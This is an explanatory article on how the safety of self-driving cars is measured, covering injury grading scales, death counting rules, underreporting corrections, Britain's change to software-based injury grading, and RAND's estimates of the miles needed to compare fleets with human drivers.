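# Measuring the safety of self-driving cars: accident severity categories and death counts

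## How crashes are graded and how deaths are counted

Researchers usually judge the safety of self-driving cars by comparing their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The result depends heavily on which crashes they count, because crashes range from scraped bumpers to deaths, and a fleet may compare well with human drivers at one level of severity and less well at another. Anyone who publishes a crash rate therefore has to choose a severity level and a way of deciding which crashes reach it. Police forces, hospitals and insurers each have their own ways of doing this, most of which predate self-driving cars.

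The term "self-driving" is used for both driverless operation and supervised driver assistance. In driverless operation, an automated system does all the driving, with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. It calls its driverless miles "rider-only", though the car is often empty. In supervised driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Examples are General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's FSD (Supervised). On the industry's scale of automation, driverless cars like Waymo's are Level 4 and supervised assistance is Level 2, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers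 fund. Supervision has its own hazards, since watching a machine is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much. A crash rate for supervised assistance therefore reflects both the machine and the person, and cannot be used as the rate for a car that drives alone.

### Grading the injured

Most American injury figures start with a police officer at the roadside, who gives each person in the crash a letter. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, devised the scale in 1966, and its name, KABCO, is simply the letters: K for killed, A for a suspected serious injury, B for a suspected minor injury, C for a possible injury and O for no apparent injury. The national definitions, which the Utah Highway Safety Office's *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event* reprints, rest on what an officer can see or hear. An A requires at least one item from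 a list:

- a cut that exposes underlying tissue or causes significant loss of blood
- a broken or distorted arm or leg
- a crush injury
- a suspected skull, chest or abdominal injury worse than bruises or small cuts
- second- or third-degree burns over at least a tenth of the body
- unconsciousness that lasts until the person leaves the scene
- paralysis

Grade B covers any lesser injury that is visible, such as a graze or a lump on the head. Grade C requires no visible wound, only limping, nausea or a complaint of pain. The officer assigns the grade using the latest information available when completing the report. It has to be changed later only if the person dies within 30 days, in which case it becomes a K.

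Police assign a letter to each person, and analysts grade the crash by the worst-hurt person. In a crash of "serious injury or worse", police graded at least one person A or K. In an any-injury crash, at least one person was reportedly hurt, however slightly. The *Glossary* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, includes even possible injuries that nobody can see.

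Police officers who grade injuries have no medical training, typically make no hands-on examination, and sometimes arrive after the ambulance has left with the victims, as Blincoe, Miller and colleagues point out in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (2023), NHTSA's study of what crashes cost the country. The Federal Highway Administration's *Suspected Serious Injury (A) Classifications* (2017), a card for the sun visors of patrol cars, gives some practical advice, for instance that a mark on the windshield might indicate a head injury and that an officer in doubt should ask the ambulance crew.

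The definitions have also changed. States long used their own wording, and in Wisconsin an A once meant an injury that kept the person from walking, driving or carrying on as before. Since April 15, 2019, the federal rule in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 23. Highways § 23.490.205 Definitions* has used the national definition of an A for "serious injuries". A change in how police grade injuries can change the number recorded as serious even when the injuries themselves are no different, as Britain has found.

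Doctors use another scale, the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine developed in 1969. It scores each injury by its threat to life, as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) or 6 (maximum, in practice fatal). A person's highest score is the maximum AIS, or MAIS. The MAIS doesn't reflect a person's other injuries, so a driver with injuries of 3, 2 and 1 in different parts of the body and a driver with a single 3 are both MAIS 3. (The Injury Severity Score adds the squares of the highest scores in the three most severely injured body regions, and would give these two drivers 14 and 9.) The International Road Traffic Accident Database recommends counting MAIS 3 or higher as a serious injury. A score requires a diagnosis, so people who see no doctor have none, and someone has to match the hospital's record with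 the police report before the score can be used to study crashes.

Researchers who have matched police records to hospital records can check the officer's letter against the doctor's score. Burdett, Li and colleagues (2020) did this for Wisconsin in *Assessing the Accuracy of “Serious Injury” Reporting*, using linked hospital data for about a sixth of the state's 2017 crashes. Police had graded 2,610 people in the linked records A, for a serious injury. Of these, 683 had a MAIS of 1 and 948 a MAIS of 2, so 62.5% were below the medical threshold of 3. Wisconsin had adopted the new national definition that January, after more than 1,000 hours of sessions for the people who would train its officers, but the share was only slightly below the 63.7% average under the old wording.

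Police also erred in the other direction, grading some serious injuries too low. Of the survivors whose injuries were serious by the medical standard (a MAIS of 3 or more), police graded 979 as A and 439, nearly a third, as B, C or O. Those 439 were only 2.5% of the people graded B, C or O, because those grades cover so many people.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the scales rather than from officers' errors. A broken arm is an A by definition, but the cost tables of Blincoe and colleagues include arm fractures at MAIS 1 and MAIS 2. The letters still correspond roughly to medical severity. In Wisconsin in 2017, the average MAIS was 2.20 for an A, 1.26 for a B and 1.12 for a C. The letters can be used to compare two groups if the same kind of officer grades both by the same definition, but they are of little use if one group has letters and the other has medical scores.

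### Tow trucks, airbags and repair bills

Other measures of severity don't depend on injuries. The simplest is whether a vehicle was towed. The national guidelines grade vehicle damage as none, minor, functional or disabling. Disabling damage means the vehicle can't be driven from the scene, so it normally requires a tow. NHTSA has required a crash to involve a towed passenger vehicle to be eligible for its Crash Investigation Sampling System, a sample of crashes that its investigators study in detail.

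A tow is easy to record, but vehicles are also towed for reasons other than damage. The predecessor of that sample included only vehicles towed because of damage. The current sample includes vehicles towed for any reason, so Blincoe and colleagues expect it to contain relatively more minor crashes. A driverless car with a broken sensor might also need a tow after a crash where a person would have driven home. It is worse when a tow requirement misses a serious crash, which can happen if a car knocks down a pedestrian, is only dented and drives away.

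An airbag crash is one in which an airbag deployed. This category leaves less room for dispute because nobody has to assess an injury, and airbags do not usually deploy in minor bumps. When IIHS researchers had to decide which crashes people would report to the police, they included every crash with a deployed airbag because these crashes involve higher impact speeds and airbags are expensive to replace. But airbag deployment does not measure harm to people outside the car, and it can miss injuries inside. For example, a rear impact can injure someone's neck without deploying the front airbags. The count also depends on whether it includes airbags in every vehicle in the crash or only those in the fleet's own car.

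Many crashes enter police records only if the damage exceeds a set sum, which Blincoe and colleagues list by state: $300 in Arizona, $1,000 in California and Texas, and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. Pennsylvania instead uses a towed vehicle as the test. The same damage can therefore make a crash reportable in one state but not in another. As IIHS notes, driverless cars also carry expensive sensors that a minor impact can damage, so more of their crashes exceed any dollar threshold.

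Suppose a driver is waiting at a red light when another car hits hers from behind. No airbag deploys, but her neck is sore, and her car has a bent rear wheel and is towed away.

| Measure | What goes into the record | Major? |
|---|---|---|
| KABCO | C if she mentions her neck, O if she does not | No |
| MAIS | 1 if a doctor finds a minor strain, nothing if she sees no doctor | No |
| Tow-away | One vehicle towed | Yes |
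| Airbag | None deployed | No |
| Property damage | A bill that may well exceed the state's threshold | Reportable, at least |

This crash would count as major for a company that includes every tow-away crash, but not for one that uses airbag deployment as its criterion. Whether it counts as an any-injury crash depends on what she told the officer. If a scan the next day showed a cracked vertebra, her MAIS might rise to 2 or more, but the police report might already be complete, with her injury graded C.

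### What counts as a road death

The federal count of traffic deaths comes from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), an annual census of fatal crashes. It includes a death if the crash involved a motor vehicle travelling on a road customarily open to the public and the person, whether inside a vehicle or not, died within 30 days of the crash.

Each part of that definition excludes some deaths. Zero Deaths Maryland's *ACRS Nontraffic Fatalities Definition* (2024), a note on that state's crash database, lists deaths that a police officer may record as fatal injuries but that can fall outside the national criteria. These include deaths on roads in gated communities, on temporarily closed roads, and in parking spaces and parking aisles, as well as deaths more than 30 days after the crash and deaths that an autopsy attributes to a medical condition. Excluding medical deaths is reasonable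 enough for comparing drivers, because someone who dies of a heart attack while driving would presumably have died of it as a passenger too.

Suicides and other deliberate acts are also excluded from the count if someone establishes the intent, which can be difficult. Blincoe and colleagues found no suicides or homicides by motor vehicle in the national file of death certificates for 2015 to 2019; the file listed every crash death as an accident. In Maryland, a state police analyst reviews the doubtful cases and marks the ones to be excluded "nontraffic". The excluded cases stay in the database, so queries with different settings will give different totals for the same year.

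FARS, which has a 30-day limit, counted 36,355 deaths in 2019. Blincoe and colleagues found 1,878 more, about 5% of the combined total, on death certificates that gave a motor vehicle crash as the underlying cause. Of these people, 437 died in hospices and 300 in nursing homes, some perhaps years after the crash. The official count can also rise after it is first published. The first figure for 2019 was 259 lower because NHTSA could not get the records of some crashes until litigation had ended.

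The most recent full-year figures are for 2025. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) projects 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, which is one death per 91 million miles or so. The 2024 rate was 1.19. For January to June 2026, NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02. The comparable rate is 1.05, for the same months of 2025, because the second half of the year tends to be deadlier.

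For the same six months, the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put deaths at 18,460 and the rate at 1.12, about a tenth higher. The Council checks its estimates against official mortality statistics, while FARS works from crashes, and the Council's wider definition of a crash death probably explains much of the gap. The gap is small compared with the disagreements over serious injuries, but it matters to anyone who compares a death rate from one source with a benchmark from the other.

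The national rate is not a fair benchmark for every fleet, because it covers freeways, rural roads, motorcycles and heavy trucks. Rates also vary widely between states. NHTSA estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, Minnesota had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles, Arizona 1.55 and Mississippi 1.60.

Deaths are easier to count and compare than injuries because nobody has to judge how severe a death is. Every state uses the same time limit for counting a death, and the police grade is updated if the patient dies later. FARS also tries to include every fatal crash, whereas Blincoe and colleagues say that no equivalent source exists for nonfatal injuries. But deaths are rare. Blincoe and colleagues' estimates for 2019 imply about 97 injury crashes and 324 damage-only crashes for each fatal one. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet must drive a very long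 way before its death count can show much about its safety. Less severe crashes are common enough to compare, but many are never reported to the police.

### Crashes missing from police records

Underreporting is the share of real crashes that never enter police records. The standard American estimates, by Blincoe and colleagues, are that police records for 2019 lack 59.7% of damage-only crashes, 31.9% of injury crashes, no fatal crashes, and 53.2% of all crashes together. The estimated share of injured people missing from police records falls as injuries get worse, from 33.9% at MAIS 1 to 27.2% at MAIS 2, 6.3% at MAIS 3, and zero at MAIS 4 and above.

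Other publications sometimes miscopy these numbers. Waymo's safety page gives the damage-only figure as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another; the correct figure is 60%.

The figures are less precise than they look. They are based on interviews in 2009 and 2010 with about 2,300 households that had been through a crash in the previous year, which the researchers combined with insurance claims and other records. The survey gave details only of the respondent's own injuries, so for the 2023 edition the researchers multiplied the earlier estimate of unreported injuries by 1.51 to allow for other people in the car, and assumed that those people had the same mix of injuries. The figures are also national averages, which Waymo acknowledges may not fit a particular city.

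Underreporting affects comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers because human drivers report fewer of their minor crashes. Operators of automated vehicles must file federal reports even for small crashes and risk harming their business if they omit one, while a human driver may choose not to report minor damage. To correct for this, an analyst divides the police count of human crashes by the share of crashes that are reported. Since 31.9% of injury crashes go unreported, that share is 0.681, and 100 injury crashes in police records represent about 147 actual crashes. (Adding 32% to the police count is an easy mistake and gives only 132.) For damage-only crashes, 100 in police records represent about 248. The correction always raises the human crash rate, which makes the automated fleet look safer by comparison, and the result depends more on the correction when the count includes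 milder crashes.

### Crashes, vehicles and people

Even when researchers agree on which crashes to include, they can count the crashes, the vehicles involved or the people hurt. If two cars each drive a million miles and then collide, hurting three people, the count is one crash, two vehicles or three people over two million miles of driving.

| What is counted | Number | Rate per million miles |
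|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Crashed vehicles | 2 | 1.0 |
| Injured people | 3 | 1.5 |

All three rates are correct. If one of the cars is driverless, its operator reports one crash in one million miles, a rate of 1.0. The right comparison is the crashed-vehicle rate, which is also 1.0 and is the kind of rate Waymo uses for its human benchmarks. Comparing the operator's rate with the crash rate for traffic as a whole, which is 0.5, would make the driverless car seem to crash twice as often as average, although both cars have the same record. This happens because the operator divides the crash by its own car's miles, while the overall rate divides it by the miles of both cars.

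In real traffic the error is somewhat less than double, because some crashes involve only one car. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 10.9 million damage-only crashes in 2019 damaged 19.3 million vehicles, or about 1.8 vehicles per crash. At that ratio, a fleet that matched human drivers would look nearly 80% worse than them.

The national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles counts deaths, not fatal crashes or the vehicles in them. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national count rises by one, while a count of vehicles in fatal crashes rises by two. An operator that compares the number of its cars in fatal crashes with the national rate is therefore mixing units again, and in crashes like this one the mismatch makes its fleet look worse.

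## Britain's change in how police grade injuries

British police sort the people hurt in a road collision into three groups: killed, seriously injured and slightly injured. Until the 2010s, officers used a written definition to judge whether a survivor's injuries were serious or slight. Many forces have since left that decision to software, and the number of serious injuries in the national statistics rose as they switched. Driverless cars did not cause this rise, so it is a good test of whether "serious injury" means the same thing from one year to the next.

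### A fixed list of injuries

With the new systems, the officer picks a person's injuries from a list, and the software grades the person by the worst one. The list is in the Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain*. A broken neck, internal injuries or a severe chest injury with difficulty breathing is "very serious". A fractured pelvis or the loss of a limb is "moderately serious", and a broken arm, a broken ankle or a deep cut is "less serious". The national statistics count all three grades as serious. Whiplash, bruises, sprains, shallow cuts and shock are slight. An officer can therefore no longer record a cyclist's broken hand as slight just because the cyclist seems otherwise fine.

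The Department for Transport expects the software's grades to be more accurate, since officers no longer have to judge overall severity. But officers still have to recognise the injury, and someone had to decide where on the list "serious" begins. In the 33 forces with injury-based systems in 2024, police recorded 21,110 serious injuries, and *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025) puts 12,795 of them, or 61%, in the "less serious" group. If "serious" began one step higher, only 8,315 would remain. That change would remove about 70% of the serious injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, compared with around half of those to car occupants.

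The software's rules have also changed. Before 2020, the most widely used system also counted hospital admission as a criterion. The Department then removed that criterion and regraded cases back to 2012, which lowered its adjusted estimates of serious injuries by 2 to 3%.

### The rise in recorded serious injuries

Surrey's police adopted that system, CRASH (Collision Recording and Sharing), in 2012, and about half of the English forces were using it by the spring of 2016. London's Metropolitan Police switched to a similar system, COPA, in the autumn of 2016. The other forces went on relying on officers' judgement, which makes them a useful comparison group. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2018) gives separate counts for each group:

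| System in use in 2017 | Serious injuries, 2015 | Serious injuries, 2017 | Change | Deaths, 2015 | Deaths, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (Metropolitan Police) | 1,916 | 3,688 | +92% | 135 | 129 |
| CRASH | 7,953 | 9,516 | +20% | 656 | 727 |
| Officer's judgement | 12,275 | 11,627 | −5% | 939 | 937 |
| Great Britain | 22,144 | 24,831 | +12% | 1,730 | 1,793 |

Deaths in the CRASH areas rose too, by 71, which is only just within the range of chance. Some of the 20% rise in serious injuries there might have been real, but most of it probably wasn't, because the whole increase came in 2016, right after most of these forces had switched, and the total number of people hurt in their areas fell by 8% over the two years.

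In London, most of the rise in recorded serious injuries between 2016 and 2017 appears to come from the change in grading. OnLondon's *London road fatalities lowest on record* gives the first figures for 2016 as 116 deaths and 2,385 serious injuries. In 2017, the first full year of COPA, police recorded 3,750 serious injuries, 57% more. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, worked with the research company TRL to estimate the 2016 count under the new arrangements. Its report *Casualties in Greater London during 2017* (2018) gives the estimate as 3,818 people killed or seriously injured, or 3,702 serious injuries after subtracting the 116 deaths. By that estimate, serious injuries rose by about 1%.

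The London estimate also corrects for online collision reporting, which the Metropolitan Police introduced late in 2016. The number of casualties in self-reported collisions rose by 35% the next year, and most of these people had slight injuries. Counts of injuries of any severity can therefore jump for administrative reasons too, even when the definition of a serious injury stays the same.

Durham's serious injuries stayed fairly steady after the switch, while those in some other forces jumped. The force told the Department that it has few enough casualties to check each grade against the injury, and that its old system had worked much like CRASH. The switch to the new software revealed that officers in different places had evidently been using "serious" differently for years.

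### Adjusting the earlier years

To compare years before and after the switch, the Office for National Statistics built a logistic regression model for the Department. The model estimates the probability that software would have graded a person's injuries as serious. Its inputs include the kind of road user, the weather, whether an officer attended, and which police force recorded the case. The adjusted count is the sum of these probabilities, so ten injured cyclists, each with a probability of 0.2, add two serious injuries to the count.

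The model gives each police force its own starting level, trend and jump at the switch. Forces that haven't switched have no jump to measure, so the model sets theirs to the median of the others. The Department for Transport's *Annex* on the method acknowledges that this assumption is unlikely to hold for every force, and attributes much of the uncertainty to "hidden differences in the meanings of 'serious' between police forces".

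The adjustment turned a national rise in serious injuries into a fall. As recorded, serious injuries in 2017 were 10% above their average for 2010 to 2014, but after adjustment they were 5% below it, while deaths were level. According to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2019), over the longer period from 2008 to 2018, recorded serious injuries fell by only 2%, but the adjusted figure fell by 20% and deaths fell by 30%.

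The adjusted numbers are estimates that depend on the model used. When the statisticians allowed each force its own trend, the adjusted national count rose by 9% for 2013 but by only 1% for 2018. The Welsh Government's *Chief statistician’s update* (2026) compares a model fitted to data from all of Great Britain with one fitted to Welsh data alone. The Welsh model gave consistently higher numbers of serious injuries, but it relied mainly on two years of data from one largely rural force, so the statisticians chose the British one. They expect to revise the historical figures every year until more Welsh forces have switched. These revisions do not affect the number of deaths.

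### Police grades and hospital records

More consistent police grades are not necessarily closer to medical ones. A broken arm counts as serious on the British list but usually falls below the medical threshold of MAIS 3. Most of the injuries that police graded A in the linked Wisconsin records also fell below that threshold.

How often an A grade overstates the injury depends partly on which agency wrote the report. *Evaluation of Law Enforcement Agency Injury Severity Assessments* covers 520 Wisconsin agencies from 2010 to 2019. Compared with medical records, 65% of A grades statewide were too high, and the share ranged from 45% to 90% between agencies. Some of that variation must be chance, since small agencies give few A grades. The type of agency made little difference. The share was 65% for the State Patrol, 64% for city police and 60% for county sheriffs.

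Pedestrian injuries are also difficult to grade because they may not be obvious at the roadside. The Carolina Center for Health Informatics' *Law Enforcement-Based Injury Severity Rating for Injured Pedestrians* (2019) matched North Carolina crash reports with hospital visits. Of 664 pedestrians with a police grade, 21 had an O (no injury) and 248 had a C (possible injury).

Problems like these led European Union member states to agree in 2013 on a medical definition of a serious road injury, MAIS 3 or more. National police definitions had differed too much for anyone to compare countries or set a common target. French police, for example, record only whether a person died within 30 days, went into hospital or did neither. *Estimated number of seriously injured road users admitted to hospital in France* explains that the police data are complete for deaths but miss many serious injuries,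 particularly among cyclists and motorcyclists who crash without involving anyone else.

Changes in hospital records can also affect injury counts based on a medical threshold. In England, about 11% of people admitted to hospital after road collisions each year from 1999 to 2010 had a MAIS of 3 or more. The share then rose every year, to 16% in 2016. The Department for Transport doubts that injuries became worse and thinks hospitals probably changed how they recorded diagnoses, which let analysts score more patients. It also found that police counts of serious injuries in England fell steadily from 1999 to 2010 while the hospital count stayed about the same. This difference arose before most forces had adopted the software, when neither definition had changed.

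### A fleet compared with a changing benchmark

Suppose officers judge that 10 people were seriously injured in a driverless fleet's crashes over 200 million miles, and 20 in human drivers' crashes over the same distance. The fleet's rate is half the human rate. The police then adopt software that raises both counts by 20%, about the same as the rise in British police forces that used CRASH.

| Grading of the fleet's crashes | Grading of the human benchmark | Fleet | Humans | Fleet's apparent advantage |
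|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Officer | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Officer | Software | 10 | 24 | 58% |
| Software | Officer | 12 | 20 | 40% |
| Software | Software | 12 | 24 | 50% |

The crashes are the same in every row, but an analyst who compares the fleet's older crashes with a newer benchmark will report a 58% advantage, and one who compares its newer crashes with an older benchmark will report 40%. If the software raised the human count by the same proportion as the Metropolitan Police's count rose, the human count would go from 20 to about 38, and the fleet's 10 would look like a 74% advantage. American benchmarks can have the same problem if they include years before a state adopted the current definition of an A injury.

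Grading both sides in the same way preserves the fleet's measured advantage only if the change raises both counts by the same proportion, which might not happen. A fleet that crashes mostly at low speed probably has a larger share of injuries near the line between slight and serious, such as broken hands that officers used to grade as slight. If the software raised the fleet's count by 40%, from 10 to 14, and the human count by 20%, from 20 to 24, the fleet's advantage would shrink from 50% to 42%.

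### What decides who survives

This regrading does not affect death counts, but whether a person dies depends on their body, the vehicle and the care they receive afterwards, as well as on the crash.

Age is one factor, since a broken rib that a 25-year-old recovers from can kill an 85-year-old. Vehicle design is another. TRL's *Equitable Occupant Protection Report* notes that cars protect the people inside considerably better than they did before Britain and Europe introduced regulatory crash tests in the late 1990s. A driverless fleet consists of fairly new cars, while the human benchmark usually includes cars of every age. Some of the difference in deaths may therefore come from better bodywork and airbags, which would have protected passengers just as well with a human driving.

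Emergency care also affects whether a crash is recorded as fatal. After identical crashes, a driver with internal bleeding may live if a surgeon can operate within the hour, but die if the nearest hospital is two hours away. Police would record the first driver as seriously injured and the second as killed. This favours a fleet that works only in large cities, close to trauma centres, if the benchmark is a national death rate that includes remote rural roads. Better intensive care can also keep a patient alive past the thirtieth day, after which a death is not counted.

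Better medical care can lower the death count while raising the serious injury count, because people who would have died are counted as seriously injured instead. This might partly explain why British deaths fell faster than adjusted serious injuries between 2008 and 2018, though fewer high-speed crashes would have a similar effect. A MAIS score is less sensitive to treatment because it describes the injury itself, so a ruptured spleen gets the same score whether or not the patient is treated in time.

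The relative risk to different road users also depends on whether deaths or injuries are counted. In Britain in 2018, cyclists and motorcyclists had similar casualty rates (5,272 and 5,686 per billion miles), but motorcyclists died four times as often (119.7 deaths per billion miles, against 29.7 for cyclists). Per mile, cyclists died slightly less often than pedestrians but were hurt about three times as often.

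In the most recent British figures, for 2025, deaths fell by 4% to 1,538, while the number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 4% to 29,918 (TRL, 2026). Such a disagreement between the two measures can be hard to interpret. More people may have survived severe crashes, or there may have been more crashes that broke bones but killed no one. Several more police forces also adopted injury-based grading that year, which raises the recorded count of serious injuries unless statisticians adjust for it.

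## RAND's calculation of the miles needed to count deaths

From 2009 to 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and were in 11 crashes. Two of the crashes hurt someone and none killed anyone. American traffic had about one death per 92 million miles, so even a fleet with bad drivers would almost certainly have had no deaths in 1.3 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, calculates how far the cars would have to drive before their death count, even a count of zero, was good evidence of how safe they are.

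### Driving without a death

The easiest case is a fleet that has not yet had a death. If deaths occur independently at a steady rate, the probability of driving a given distance without one is about e^(−rate × miles). A fleet that is only as safe as human drivers will probably have a clean record over a short distance, but over a long one it would have to be very lucky. Statisticians usually set the limit of acceptable luck at 5%, which gives:

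e^(−rate × miles) = 0.05

miles = −ln(0.05) / rate ≈ 3 / rate

The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0000000109, the deaths per mile, gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock reach the same answer by raising the probability of driving one mile without a death, 99.9999989%, to the power of the number of miles.

The number of miles needed depends on the confidence level required. At 50%, which carmakers sometimes accept for vehicle components, 64 million miles would be enough. At 99%, the distance rises to 422 million miles.

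The test is also hard to pass. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a fifth of the human rate would have a 55% chance. A death during the test therefore doesn't show that a fleet is dangerous. Completing the miles without a death shows that the fleet's death rate is probably no higher than that of human drivers, but not how much lower it is.

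### Measuring a rate and proving an improvement

Any real fleet will eventually have a death, so Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate with some precision. At the 95% confidence level, the margin of error, as a share of the estimated rate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many.

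Proving that a fleet is better than human drivers is a different problem. Suppose that its true rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. With H for the human rate and A for the automated one, the required distance is:

miles = A × ((1.645 + z) / (H − A))²

Here 1.645 sets the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet safer at 5%, and z sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real improvement. If z is 0, the power is 50% and the required distance is 5 billion miles. A test of that length would miss a real 20% improvement half the time. Raising the power to 80% means setting z to 0.842, which increases the required distance to 11 billion miles. Over that distance, the fleet would have about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124.

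Accounts of the RAND study cite different mileages because the number of miles needed depends on the statistical power and the size of the improvement to be proved. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, cites 5 billion miles, the figure for 50% power. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes the full range, from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The largest figures are for proving very small improvements. For example, it would take 215 billion miles to prove a 5% reduction in deaths with 80% power.

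The study's main results, with the equivalents for injuries and crashes, are:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

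Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 518 years to prove a 20% reduction in deaths. They concluded that companies could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. They recommended adding simulation and other methods, running pilot projects, and writing regulations that could change as evidence came in.

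*Driving to Safety* acknowledges that even these distances are optimistic, because its calculation treats the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles improved. It also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Without them the human rate would be lower, and a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive more miles to show that it matched that rate.

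### When deaths are few

The formulas for precision and improvement rely on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which approximates large counts well. Young objects that it is inaccurate for small counts. Kalra and Paddock say the approximation is suitable when the expected number of events is above 30. Their 20% example meets that condition, with 43 deaths at 50% power and 99 at 80%.

The objection is correct for large improvements. For a 90% reduction in deaths, the same formula gives only 70 million miles. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a death, so a record of no deaths over that distance would not prove that a fleet was safer.

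Young instead used an exact method for small counts, from zero to ten fatal crashes, and applied it to data from companies including Waymo, Uber, Tesla and Volvo. He found that the required distances were "only in the millions" of miles for fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China, but 1.9 billion miles for Sweden, where human drivers have very few fatal crashes.

This contradicts RAND less than it seems to, because Young's target was "Vision Zero", a fleet with few or no fatal crashes, while RAND's billions of miles are for a fleet only modestly better than human drivers. Young's method also counts only half the probability of the observed result. For a fleet without deaths, that would lower RAND's 275 million miles to about 211 million, a useful reduction but still the same order of magnitude.

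Calculated with exact methods at RAND's benchmark and 95% confidence, the required distance rises from 275 million miles if the fleet has no deaths to 435 million after one death, 578 million after two and 711 million after three.

### Why passing 275 million miles settles little

Waymo counted 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, up from 170.7 million six months earlier, though the newer total includes 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. In October, a Chinese news item, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Waymo's parent Alphabet, said Waymo had passed 300 million "autonomous" miles, which might include some with a person at the wheel. At the pace of the first half of 2026, driverless miles alone would have passed 300 million by September.

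Waymo has now driven the 275 million miles that RAND calculated, but that figure applies to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 127 million miles, although Zipper notes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. A fleet with two deaths would need to drive 578 million miles to pass the same test.

RAND's benchmark is also the wrong one for Waymo. It measures deaths per mile on every kind of road, while an operator counts how many of its own cars are in fatal crashes, mostly on city streets. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2023) provide a better match in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. They counted the cars and light trucks in fatal crashes in 2022, excluding highways. The rates per billion miles were 18.0 vehicles nationally, 23.5 in Los Angeles County, 24.2 in Maricopa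 County, which contains Phoenix, and 39.5 in San Francisco.

With these rates, the zero-event formula requires 166 million miles without a fatal crash at the national rate, but only 76 million at San Francisco's. The San Francisco distance is shorter because a fleet with a higher fatal crash rate is less likely to drive a given distance without a fatal crash.

Freeways have the opposite effect. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025), by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, the freeway rate ranges from about 5 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles in Phoenix to 14 in Atlanta. A fleet that drove only on Phoenix freeways would need about 600 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is safer than human drivers there. If Waymo moves more of its driving onto freeways, it will probably be in fewer fatal crashes per mile, but it will need more miles to show that it is safer than human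 drivers on those roads.

Cities differ even more widely. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares the 50 most populous American urban areas. The fatal crash rate in Memphis was 7.5 times Boston's, and driving on weekend nights was 6.2 times as risky as weekday daytime driving. The time of day matters for taxis because they may do much of their work when bars close. Waymo adjusts its injury benchmarks for where in a city its cars drive but not for the time of day, because the public data on human mileage are annual averages.

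### Miles needed at each level of severity

A fleet needs far fewer miles to show a reduction in injuries than in deaths. Scanlon and colleagues calculated the distances with a formula that allows for a 5% risk of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one:

miles = ((1.96√H + 0.84√A) / (H − A))²

Applying it to the benchmarks on Waymo's safety page and to two fatal-crash benchmarks gives the following distances. All the benchmarks are crashed-vehicle rates.

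| Crashes counted | Human benchmark per million miles | Miles to detect a 50% reduction | Miles to detect an 80% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-injury | 3.77 | 6.9 million | 2.3 million |
| Airbag, in any vehicle | 1.61 | 16 million | 5.3 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 124 million | 41 million |
| Fatal, national surface streets | 0.018 | 1,451 million | 474 million |
| Fatal, weighted to Waymo's cities | 0.029 | 894 million | 292 million |

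The last row averages the rates for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in proportion to Waymo's miles in each area. It is rougher than the others because San Francisco's rate is based on only 34 vehicles in one year, and because Waymo's Bay Area miles extend well beyond the city, to places where fatal crashes are probably less common.

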